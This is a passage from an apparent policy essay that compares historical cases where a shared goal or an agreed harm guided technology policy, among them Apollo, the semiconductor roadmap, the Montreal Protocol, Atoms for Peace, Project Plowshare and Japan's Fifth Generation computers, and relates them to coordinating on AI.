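The legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that people can often do without a common vision because they can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. In a 1995 article he called such agreements "incompletely theorized agreements". Judges who hold opposite theories of law often reach the same verdict. Two people may vote for the same law to protect an endangered species, one because the species may be useful to medicine and the other because God made it. Neither has to defeat the other's deepest beliefs, so people who lose one argument have less reason to fear the next.

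Someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of unemployment might both support compulsory testing of new AI models. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), a Future of Life Institute announcement, sets out AI principles backed by conservative, progressive and civil society groups. These groups presumably don't want the same society. The institute presented the principles as part of a growing backlash against "Silicon Valley overreach". So the coalition shares an opponent as well as principles, and it is hard to tell from the outside which holds it together.

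Agreement on measures can also help in the harder version of the two-developer game. A shared vision failed there because racing alone had a payoff of 5, and a law with inspections and fines can lower that payoff. The legislators who vote for the law don't need to share a vision of the future.

An agreement on measures without agreement on the reasons for them can fail when circumstances change. If testers certify a model as safe and it then replaces half the country's accountants, the person afraid of extinction may be content while the one afraid of unemployment is not. Allies who have never discussed their reasons can't predict when they will disagree, which matters in a game where restraint depends on trusting the other side. They may also have no shared position on questions that existing measures don't cover, and a new technology raises many of those. Sunstein himself didn't think such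 agreements were enough for every case, since people sometimes have to argue about the theory.

### Markets without a destination

Some economists would say that a shared vision requires too much agreement. In a market, millions of people with different goals adjust to prices, and nobody has to approve of anyone else's plans. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics states that if markets are competitive and complete, with no external harms such as pollution, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. On this view, a government facing superintelligence should prevent monopoly, tax external harms, and let the future emerge. The government would still influence the future, but by setting rules rather than choosing an outcome.

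Pareto efficiency is a low bar, however. If the economy grew a thousandfold and one person received all the growth, while eight billion others lived exactly as they do now, the outcome could still be efficient. The second theorem states that, under further conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a fair one, if the government first redistributes wealth in the right way. Markets can't determine which redistribution is right. At present, most people get a share by selling their work, without anybody having to decide on it. If AI made most human work worth very little, redistribution would determine nearly everything about how people lived, and voters would have to agree on at least that part of the future.

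Taxing harm is also difficult. Dafoe describes the main dangers of AI as external harms that may be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations. A government can't collect a tax after an extinction, so it would have to charge for the risk in advance. Suppose it values a life at $1 million. If training a model has a one in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people, the expected loss is 800,000 lives and the tax should be $800 billion. If the chance is one in 10 million, the tax should be $800 million. An error in the estimate could therefore stop the whole industry or leave it almost untouched, and there is no market price to check the estimate against.

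## Historical cases in which a vision guided policy

Governments and companies have sometimes guided a technology's development for years by a goal they wrote down near the start. Project Apollo's goal was to land on the Moon, and the semiconductor industry's was to fit more transistors onto a chip on a set timetable. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, by comparison, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They agreed on a harm without ever discussing what an ideal society would look like.

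### Apollo

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely before the decade was out. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, which reprints the speech, he wanted $531 million for the 1962 financial year and expected to need another $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five years. He added that it would be better not to go at all than to go half way. The target was clear enough that the public would know by the end of the decade whether the country had met it, but it was narrow as a vision of the future because it didn't describe how people on Earth would live afterwards.

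According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA was considering plans for a crewed Moon landing by 1959. When Kennedy took office, he found some extra money for a bigger rocket but little for Apollo, whose planners then aimed only to fly round the Moon. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and days later an American-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". NASA had been considering a landing for about two years when he asked Congress to pay for it, six weeks after Gagarin's flight had embarrassed him.

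In a taped private meeting on 21 November 1962, President Kennedy and James Webb, the head of NASA, discussed whether the agency needed about $400 million more to keep the Moon landing from slipping by six months. Webb thought the landing was one of several top priorities and preferred the broader aim of "preeminence in space". In the *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Kennedy tells him that everything NASA does should be tied to "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians" and that the rest can wait six or nine months. Otherwise, he says, the country shouldn't be spending this kind of money, "because I'm not that interested in space".

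This fits what Kennedy did elsewhere, which makes it harder to discount as a president pressing a reluctant official. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, an analysis of the recording, notes that ten days after his speech he suggested to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that they run a joint mission, and that he was quietly looking for ways out of his commitment. He repeated the offer at the United Nations in 1963. On another tape from that year, released by the JFK Library (2011), he worries that without some military use the programme will "look like a stunt". But the military case was weak. According to The Space Review, Webb told Kennedy that the defence secretary would not support the programme as having substantial military value.

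In late 1962, the Americans had no solid evidence that anyone was racing them to the Moon. The Soviet government did not commit to a landing until 1964, and before then it doubted that the Americans were serious. Like the developers in the assurance game, Kennedy acted on what he expected the other side to do.

Polls from the 1960s do not show the national enthusiasm for Apollo that people now associate with the period. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) gathers polls from throughout the decade and finds only one, taken around the time of the landing in July 1969, in which a majority (53%) said that Apollo justified its cost. Over the same period, between 45% and 60% of the public said the government was spending too much on space. The answers depended somewhat on the question. In a Harris survey of July 1967, 34% thought the space programme was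 worth $4 billion a year and 54% did not (SpaceRef, *Space Travel in the 21st Century*), while the public split 43% to 46% on the landing itself (HuffPost).

Congress supported the Moon program much more strongly than the public did. Legislators from both parties endorsed the goal, and Webb told Kennedy at a 1962 meeting that NASA's funding had so far passed unanimously in the House and in the Senate committee. Launius describes the public's attitude as "general acquiescence" and concludes that the government went to the Moon for Cold War reasons.

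The deadline changed NASA's decisions. George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight at NASA in 1963, calculated that at the existing pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He therefore cut the number of uncrewed test flights of the Saturn V rocket from six to three, of which NASA flew two, and had engineers test all the stages together instead of one at a time. Without a public date, he would have had little reason to take that risk. But according to NASA's analysis, the lunar module ultimately determined the schedule, because its designers had technical problems that more money would not have solved any sooner.

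Money is the most obvious alternative explanation for Apollo's success. The United States spent $25.8 billion on the programme between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. According to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026), annual funding rose tenfold in the first few years, to a peak of about $42 billion in today's money, and NASA's workforce grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964. Artemis, the current American programme to return to the Moon, has had a president's directive since 2017 but receives only about $6 billion a year. NASA plans the first Artemis landing for 2028, eleven years after the directive, whereas Apollo took eight years even though the United States began with only fifteen minutes of experience in human spaceflight.

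On the twentieth anniversary of the first Moon landing, in 1989, President George H. W. Bush proposed returning to the Moon and then going on to Mars. A year later he set 2019 as the date for reaching Mars. His proposal is the closest thing to a test of whether a speech like Kennedy's could win funding without a rival. Bush had a vision, a deadline and a much more experienced space agency than Kennedy had, but no serious rival, because the Soviet Union was falling apart. Cost estimates reached about $500 billion, and Congress gave the plan almost nothing.

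Apollo was therefore driven mainly by rivalry with the Soviet Union. The vision still mattered because it determined what engineers would build, and the Americans could have answered Gagarin's flight with a space station instead. Kennedy's goal of landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade gave hundreds of thousands of people one thing to work on and a way to tell when they had finished, but it gave them nothing to work on afterward. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, and NASA told Congress that it had accomplished Apollo's objectives and needed no more money for the program in 1974.

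### How Moore's law became a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at how many components a chip should hold to make the cost per component as low as possible. The number had roughly doubled every year and stood at around 60. Moore guessed that it would keep doubling every year for another decade, a roughly thousandfold increase, and reach about 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, or a 32-fold increase per decade.

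At this stage Moore's law was a forecast that nobody was obliged to fulfil, but Moore did a good deal to change that. The historian Christophe Lécuyer describes in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) how Moore used the law at Fairchild and then at Intel, which he co-founded, to push engineers, sell chips and outcompete other firms. Intel could not keep to the law by itself because it bought its materials and manufacturing equipment from other companies. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and later helped set up a formal roadmap.

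Competition from Japan also helped bring about the roadmap. Japanese firms overtook American ones in world chip sales in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 the American government and fourteen companies set up a research consortium, Sematech, to catch up. In 1992 the American industry association brought together engineers from companies, universities and government laboratories to work out what the next fifteen years of Moore's law would require. Firms from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

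The semiconductor industry's roadmap had tables listing, year by year, how narrow a chip's features should be and what that required of lenses, chemicals, wiring and testing. Red cells marked requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, so any researcher could see which problems needed solving and by what year.

The roadmap meets the definition of a shared vision better than Apollo does, at least within the industry. Fierce competitors had all helped to write it, and each knew that the others had. But it was even narrower than Kennedy's goal, and nobody asked the public whether it wanted denser chips by 2010 or how it would like to use them.

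### How a promise becomes a requirement

In the 1990s the Dutch scholars Harro van Lente and Arie Rip explained how such forecasts come to bind people. In *Promising technology*, van Lente (1993) argued that promises about technology turn into requirements, and the two later applied the idea to Moore's law. The process usually begins when someone announces that a technology could do something valuable. The announcement is vague, and nobody can check it yet. Others accept it by repeating it in grant proposals, business plans and conference talks.

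Once enough of them have done so, the promise moves onto the agenda, and a research manager who ignores it now has to explain why. Engineers then break it down into specifications, such as a lens that can print lines of a certain width by a certain year. Managers set aside money and staff for each specification, and the engineers can work for years without showing a profit. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, call this a protected space. If the work succeeds, the next promise is easier to believe and the cycle starts again. Borup and Konrad add that the gap between promise and reality may shrink with each round, but not always. Sometimes expectations swell and then collapse, and people stop coordinating around the promise.

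Firms in this cycle invest partly because they expect other firms to invest. A company that builds machines for printing circuits earns nothing from a better lens if chemical companies haven't developed a coating to go with it, so it needs some assurance that the coating will be ready on time. A chipmaker that expects its competitors to sell chips twice as dense in two years has to match them or lose its customers. This is true even if its managers don't believe Moore's law themselves, as long as they think their competitors do.

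A text posted under the names of Disco and van der Meulen (2009) lists decisions that were guided by Moore's law. Laboratories planned their work by it and worked harder when they seemed likely to fall behind. Companies used it to decide whether to develop products, such as compact disc players, that needed chips nobody could make yet. Governments in Japan, the United States and Europe subsidized their own firms to help them meet its predictions. Joly and Le Renard (2021) write that technological promises in general make a new technology seem necessary and draw many people into the same expectations.

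The roadmap did not have to stop firms from moving early, because doing so only brought the shared future closer. The 1994 edition set 2001 as the date for chips with features 180 nanometres wide, but firms tried to beat that date, and the 1997 edition moved it to 1999. An agreement to hold back would have to stop firms from moving early, so the roadmap's success is weak evidence that rivals could keep to a timetable for going slower.

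It is harder to say how much of the progress the belief caused. *Establishing Moore's Law*, by the management scholar Mollick, introduces the law as a key example of a self-fulfilling prophecy and quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's complaint that almost nobody had studied what determined the pattern. The trend was already about thirty years old when the industry wrote its first roadmap, so the roadmap can't have started it. Shrinking a transistor also made it cheaper and faster, so firms had reason to do it whatever they believed about the law. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* attributes the trend more to collective behaviour than to nature, but adds that people have continually reformulated the law to keep it accurate, which made it easier to meet than a fixed prediction.

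Around 2000, Intel's managers expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz within about a decade. They had the same engineers and customers as they did for increasing transistor density, and were about as confident. But faster chips overheated, and clock speeds barely rose from about 2005. Expectations seem to have sustained the industry's progress where it was physically possible, and perhaps sped it up, but they could not overcome physical limits.

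Expectations can also lead a whole industry to invest in the wrong technology. Van Lente's other example was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. Japan and Europe each spent heavily on analogue systems in the 1980s, partly because each feared the other's system, and digital television then made both obsolete.

### How the roadmap ended

The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. According to HPCwire, it predicted that the traditional shrinking of transistors would stop being economical in 2021, but insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time and criticised the media for so often declaring it dead. Manufacturers have kept packing more transistors onto chips, partly by changing their shape and stacking components, at a much higher cost. A successor roadmap under the engineering association IEEE covers whole computing systems and puts less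 weight on density.

Consolidation in the industry was part of the reason, along with physics. About twenty companies made the most advanced chips around 2001, and by the mid-2010s only four did. A public timetable is useful when dozens of firms and hundreds of suppliers have to guess one another's plans, but four firms can talk to their suppliers directly. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC bought stakes in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, to help pay for the next generation of them. By then the most important firms could coordinate by contract, so they needed the shared vision less.

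### Agreeing on a harm: the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam precisely because they hardly react with anything. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would therefore survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), then gives it up to a free oxygen atom and is ready to begin again:

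Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Destroying ozone doesn't use up chlorine, so one chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Less ozone would let more ultraviolet light through and cause more skin cancer.

This was a hypothesis about damage nobody had yet observed. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar steps. World production fell for several years, then began to rise again as other uses grew and other countries did little.

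In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. No model had predicted this, and scientists did not yet agree on the cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that delegates therefore left the ozone hole out of the talks that followed and relied on global models, though they probably still had it in mind.

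On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and to halve it by the end of the century, while poorer countries could wait ten years before starting. As the evidence grew stronger, governments tightened the timetable. In London in 1990 they agreed to eliminate CFCs by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol by 2009.

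Substitutes made this much easier, but they still had to be developed. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had dropped most of its research into alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely and the alternatives would have cost more. In 1986 the company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if there was a market for them, and the protocol created that market. A firm that expected every large economy to restrict CFCs had a good reason to build a factory for substitutes, and a stronger one if it thought its competitors were doing the same. Van Lente and Rip describe the same mechanism, except that here a treaty set the requirement and the promise was only to eliminate a chemical.

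The treaty also made it costly to stay outside by requiring members to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries that had not joined. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that once most of the market was inside the treaty, an outsider lost more from these restrictions than it saved by ignoring the rules. Poorer countries also wanted money, and China and India joined after richer countries created a fund at the 1990 meeting to pay for the switch away from CFCs.

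The results are unusually well measured. Scientists sample the air at remote stations and work out emissions from the amount of each gas and how slowly it breaks down. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, fell from more than 300,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to somewhat over 50,000 in the decade to 2012, most of it leaking from old foam and equipment. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012, which suggested that someone was making the gas again. Another team traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise.

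We have only models to estimate what would have happened without the 1987 Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, the simulated world had lost two-thirds of its ozone. Growth of 3% for decades is a guess, and frightened governments might have acted later without a treaty. But production had been rising again just before 1987, so the problem was unlikely to solve itself.

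Governments had an easier task with CFCs than with most harms, because a few companies made most of them and the chemicals were a small part of the economy. The United States also had much to gain. Sunstein, in a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, cited official estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion even if no other country followed, so the United States needed little assurance about what its rivals would do.

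If a vision has to be more than the absence of a harm, Schneier and Sanders's claim that we can't create a positive future without a vision of it looks wrong, unless they would deny that a future with far fewer cancers is positive. The delegates did have a vision if a world with its ozone layer intact counts as one, but we can describe the opposite of every harm in this way, so by that standard everyone has always had a vision.

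But agreeing only on a harm had a drawback. Governments designed the treaty to eliminate chemicals that destroyed ozone, and industry replaced them with hydrofluorocarbons, which leave ozone alone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments then had to agree in Kigali in 2016 to cut those as well. A Popperian would say that this is how learning from mistakes is supposed to work, and the correction came in less than thirty years. A broader goal, such as refrigeration that does no lasting damage to the atmosphere, might have led governments to deal with both problems at once. It might also have stalled the talks, since in 1987 they were far from agreeing on the climate.

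### Narrow goals and forgotten failures

Each of these goals was a quantity or an event that an outsider could check, such as a man on the Moon, the width of a line in nanometres, or tonnes of CFCs compared with 1986. These cases therefore support setting specific technical targets. None of the goals described a society, so the cases give much less support to the kind of vision that Unger or Tegmark wants, which would describe life with a transformative technology. Specificity probably helped because engineers and officials could turn the goal into next year's work, and because rivals could see whether the others were doing their part.

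The deadlines worked when somebody stood to lose by missing them. Kennedy feared coming second, chipmakers feared their competitors, and a government that broke the ozone treaty risked its trade. Nobody stood to lose if Bush's 2019 deadline was missed. Taxpayers funded Apollo, while customers mostly paid for chips and for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, so lavish public spending isn't essential. But in every successful case, someone with a budget expected to gain from the goal or to suffer without it.

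The organisers seem to have needed little consent beyond that of whoever could block the plan or profit by defecting from it. For Apollo that meant Congress, and for the roadmap it meant the chipmakers and their suppliers. The Montreal Protocol needed almost every government, because a single large country outside it could have undone the work of the others. This requirement is weaker than the claim about endorsement, and meeting it doesn't show that the public got the future it wanted. Most Americans in the 1960s would rather have spent the Apollo money on something else, and in one Harris poll 57% preferred to spend it on desalinating seawater.

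Majorities have approved of Apollo only since the 1980s, according to HuffPost. The New Atlantis cites a Harris survey from April 1970, nine months after the landing, in which 56% said the programme had not been worth the money and 39% said it had. Scientific American therefore dates the change too early when it says that people mostly forgot their earlier scepticism after the landing. A politician who remembers Apollo as a dream the whole country shared is remembering an opinion that formed after the programme had ended.

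Failed visions are often forgotten, and almost nobody cites Project Independence when arguing about whether visions work. President Nixon announced it in November 1973, during the Arab oil embargo, and asked Americans to work "in the spirit of Apollo" so that they could meet their own energy needs by the end of the decade. The goal was specific and had a deadline, and most of the country disliked depending on foreign oil. But the United States imported more oil in 1980 than it had in 1973.

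## Historical cases in which a vision misled policy

Governments have also spent heavily on visions that turned out to be wrong about cost, demand or what the public would accept. The main case is civilian nuclear power, which became a large industry but disappointed mostly because its promoters had promised more. Two smaller programmes failed more completely: the American government's attempt to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear bombs, and Japan's attempt to build computers that could reason.

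### Atoms for Peace

On 8 December 1953, four months after the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb, President Eisenhower told the United Nations how destructive nuclear weapons had become. In the same speech, *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and distribute it for farming, medicine and especially electricity generation in "the power-starved areas of the world". He said the contributing countries would then be serving "the needs rather than the fears of mankind".

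Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech proposed what became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, but it gave no budget or date. Distillations' *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024) is therefore unfair to say that the speech contained no proposals or goals. Eisenhower also made the technology sound further along than it was, calling peaceful atomic power "no dream of the future". At the time, an experimental reactor in Idaho had produced about 100 kilowatts, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. The first full-scale American nuclear power station did not reach full power for another four years.

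This vision was more widely shared than Apollo's. The Soviet Union and India joined the agency along with the United States, and each could see that the others had joined. Washington wanted to spread American reactors and expertise, while poorer countries wanted electricity. But their endorsement did nothing to correct the vision's mistakes about cost, because few of these countries could check for them.

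### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss told a meeting of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter" and would know of great famines only from history. Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made America's nuclear weapons and also promoted and regulated its civilian reactors. Some defenders later argued that he meant fusion, which the AEC was researching in secret. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes that he found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Days after the speech, Strauss repeated the prediction on the radio when reporters asked him about ordinary reactors.

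Strauss said he was speaking for himself, and the electricity companies were unhappy about it. One company president called the idea a myth and identified its main flaw, which was that fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. According to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* (1994), building a plant accounted for 60 to 70% of the cost of its electricity. Even with free fuel and no staff, nuclear electricity would have cost more than half as much as it did.

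The government subsidised reactors anyway. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own them, and the AEC offered those companies money and help with research. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for a catastrophic accident. Federal money had also developed the light-water reactor for submarines, which helped make it the standard design for power stations. Yet a congressional report of 1954 had ranked one version of it as the least promising of the proposed designs for producing cheap power, according to Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?*

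General Electric and Westinghouse then sold several plants at fixed prices and paid for the overruns themselves, so the first buyers didn't bear the true cost. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973. American companies also supplied 80% of the world's commercial reactors before 1980. Gielecki and Hewlett report how the costs of 75 American plants compared with the first estimates, leaving out interest, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt:

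| Construction began | Plants | First estimate | Actual cost | Actual cost as a multiple of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities learned from experience, but too slowly. They first estimated that plants begun in 1974 and 1975 would cost $615 per kilowatt, almost exactly the final cost of the 1966 and 1967 plants. By then builders were working on much larger reactors, mostly custom-built, and later had to make expensive safety changes. Cost overruns are common in large engineering projects, including many with no such vision behind them, so the vision probably wasn't the only cause.

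The AEC's forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. It predicted 2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1960 (a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor) and then admitted, according to Time, that the country would be lucky to have 0.75. In 1962 it projected 40 gigawatts by 1980, when the country actually had about 52. Resources for the Future, a research institute, noted in the 1960s that the AEC kept raising its long-range projections as orders surged. In 1972 the AEC forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by 2000, roughly eight to fifteen times the actual figure of about 98.

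Much of that error concerned electricity in general. Demand grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but growth then slowed to 2.9%. Over 27 years, the first rate multiplies demand by 8.6 and the second by 2.2, so extending the old trend from 1973 to 2000 would have overestimated demand fourfold. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes several models from the early 1970s that greatly overestimated American energy use. Allowing for the error in total demand would leave the AEC wrong by a further factor of two to four about nuclear power itself. Even so, reactors produced 21% of American electricity in 1993, which would count as a success for most energy programmes.

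### The inspectors and India's bomb

Eisenhower thought one virtue of his Atoms for Peace plan was that countries could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of negotiating worldwide inspections. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but no outside inspector had the right to check. On 18 May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor. The Indian government called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a concept the United States had promoted for years.

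The same vision also led to the inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires countries without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not diverting civilian material into bombs, and more than 180 countries now have safeguards agreements with the agency. The bank of donated fissile material, central to Eisenhower's plan, never became significant. After the Indian test, the main exporting countries formed a group to agree on stricter rules for nuclear sales.

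It is difficult to tell whether Atoms for Peace led to more nuclear-armed countries or fewer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Inspections probably helped keep the number down, as did American promises to defend Germany and Japan. India might have built a suitable reactor on its own a few years later, and Eisenhower himself expected the knowledge to spread. Exporters could have reduced the risk by insisting on inspections from the start, but they might then have ended up with no agency, since an American plan for international control of atomic energy had collapsed in 1946 partly over inspections.

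### One technology, two national visions

South Korea adopted peaceful nuclear technology for a different purpose than the United States did. Jasanoff and Kim use speeches, laws and court cases to contrast American "containment" with Korean "atoms for development." President Syngman Rhee spoke at an Atoms for Peace exhibition in Seoul in 1956, and the next year he asked a physicist whether atomic bombs were feasible. Park Chung Hee, who took power in a coup in 1961, issued a constitution in 1972 that called for promoting science and technology to develop the economy.

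The two visions seem to have affected the law. By 2001 South Korea had limited liability for a nuclear accident to 50 billion won, or roughly $40 million, while the American limit was about $10 billion, or about 250 times higher. The American economy was only some twenty times larger. This fits Jasanoff and Kim's account, but it also fits the simpler explanation that until 1987 South Korea's governments didn't need to reassure voters.

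The American nuclear boom had ended before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, one of the shocks that Jasanoff and Kim compare. Utilities placed their last order of that era in 1978 and never completed a reactor ordered after 1973. The accident brought stricter regulation, which made reactors more expensive to run. According to a private study that Gielecki and Hewlett cite, the average American plant had 150 employees in 1977 and more than 1,000 in 1990.

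South Korea kept building reactors, increasingly to a standard design. A 2016 comparison by Jessica Lovering and colleagues found that construction costs there had fallen, although it relied on figures from the Korean industry. The promise of affordable nuclear power may therefore have been less misleading where one state-owned company repeatedly built similar reactors. Local people had little say in this. When the government chose the rural town of Buan for a nuclear waste site in 2003, residents protested until it gave up. *A Site of Bounded Imaginaries* finds that nuclear policy had left little room for residents' own ideas of a good future.

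### Project Plowshare

American weapons scientists took the idea of a peaceful atom furthest. In 1957 the AEC set up Project Plowshare, named after the biblical verse about beating swords into ploughshares, to find industrial uses for nuclear explosions. The scientists hoped to dig canals and harbours, reach minerals and release natural gas. Edward Teller, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, liked to say that if your mountain was in the wrong place, you should "drop us a card". After Egypt closed the Suez Canal in 1956, researchers at the laboratory calculated that 520 nuclear explosions could cut a replacement through the Negev desert in Israel.

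The first serious plan was Project Chariot, which proposed to blast out a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska with six bombs totalling 2.4 megatons. The sea there was frozen for nine months of the year, and the coal deposits Teller said the harbour would open up were far away. The Inupiat village of Point Hope was about 50 kilometres from the site. Biologists working for the AEC found that lichen in the area had absorbed fallout from earlier weapons tests, that caribou ate the lichen, and that the villagers ate the caribou. The AEC dropped the plan in 1962.

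Between December 1961 and May 1973 the United States carried out 27 Plowshare nuclear tests with 35 detonations, according to the Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*. The first vented radioactive steam in front of several hundred spectators. The second, Sedan, left a crater 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert and sent fallout as far as Illinois. In 1970 a commission studying a new canal across Central America advised the president not to base any decision on excavation with nuclear explosives, which might have required the evacuation of 30,000 people.

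The programme had more technical success with gas. Three tests broke up dense rock under New Mexico and Colorado. The first two greatly increased the flow of gas but left it radioactive, and nobody ever sold it. Officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40% of the $82 million invested. Distillations puts the cost of the whole programme at $700 million and says it achieved none of its aims. The idea did have some use elsewhere, as the Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions and put out several burning gas wells with them.

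Plowshare lasted until 1975 according to the Department of Energy, and until 1977 according to Pell. It lasted that long partly because Livermore could learn about bombs from the tests even when they revealed little about building harbours. Going by the purposes the department lists, 15 of the 27 tests were mainly for developing explosives, and only three had an industrial partner. The AEC also both promoted the programme and judged its safety. Private companies paid most of the cost of the last two gas tests, which made it easier for the government to continue.

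The aims also kept changing. When harbours looked impossible, the programme's leaders turned to canals, and then to gas. A moratorium stopped all testing for almost three years after 1958, and a 1963 treaty banned explosions that spread fallout across borders, so supporters could always say that Plowshare had not had a fair trial. The historian Scott Kaufman's book on Plowshare gives this argument some support; according to a reviewer, it identifies the test ban as the greatest obstacle. But even after 27 tests, a Livermore review, *Summary of U. S. PNE experience*, concluded that more research would be needed to prove any peaceful use in the United States.

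Pell thinks supporters believed that something constructive had to come of such a destructive technology. That belief would explain why ordinary disappointments did little to discourage them, though its effect is hard to separate from that of Livermore's interest in its own budget.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer, the Fifth Generation, that could reason with knowledge and eventually understand speech and translate languages. The engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. Given the facts that Aiko is Ken's mother and Ken is Yumi's father, and a rule defining "grandmother", the computer can deduce that Aiko is Yumi's grandmother. The new machines would have hundreds of processors making such deductions at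 once.

The project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). They built five models of the machine, two of which are now in a museum. One had 512 processors, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, says the system was the fastest in the world for its purpose. But few companies wanted one, as ordinary computers had become fast and cheap enough to run logic programs, and the hard problems in speech and translation turned out to need much more than efficient deduction.

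Americans reacted much more dramatically. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing. The same year, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence, including a vehicle that could drive itself. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, its leaders used the Japanese project to sell the programme to Congress, although they had other reasons for wanting it. Private companies also formed a research consortium in Texas in response, although Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* says that the American government founded it.

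In 1983 Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips, so a reasonable American official could have expected the same in computers. That threat never arrived, and the officials' request for more than twice Japan's budget looks bad in hindsight, but it was not necessarily opportunistic. The episode still counts against the idea that a hopeful vision leaves less room for people to exploit fear, because American officials used Japan's hopeful vision to frighten Congress.

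### Four possible causes of failure

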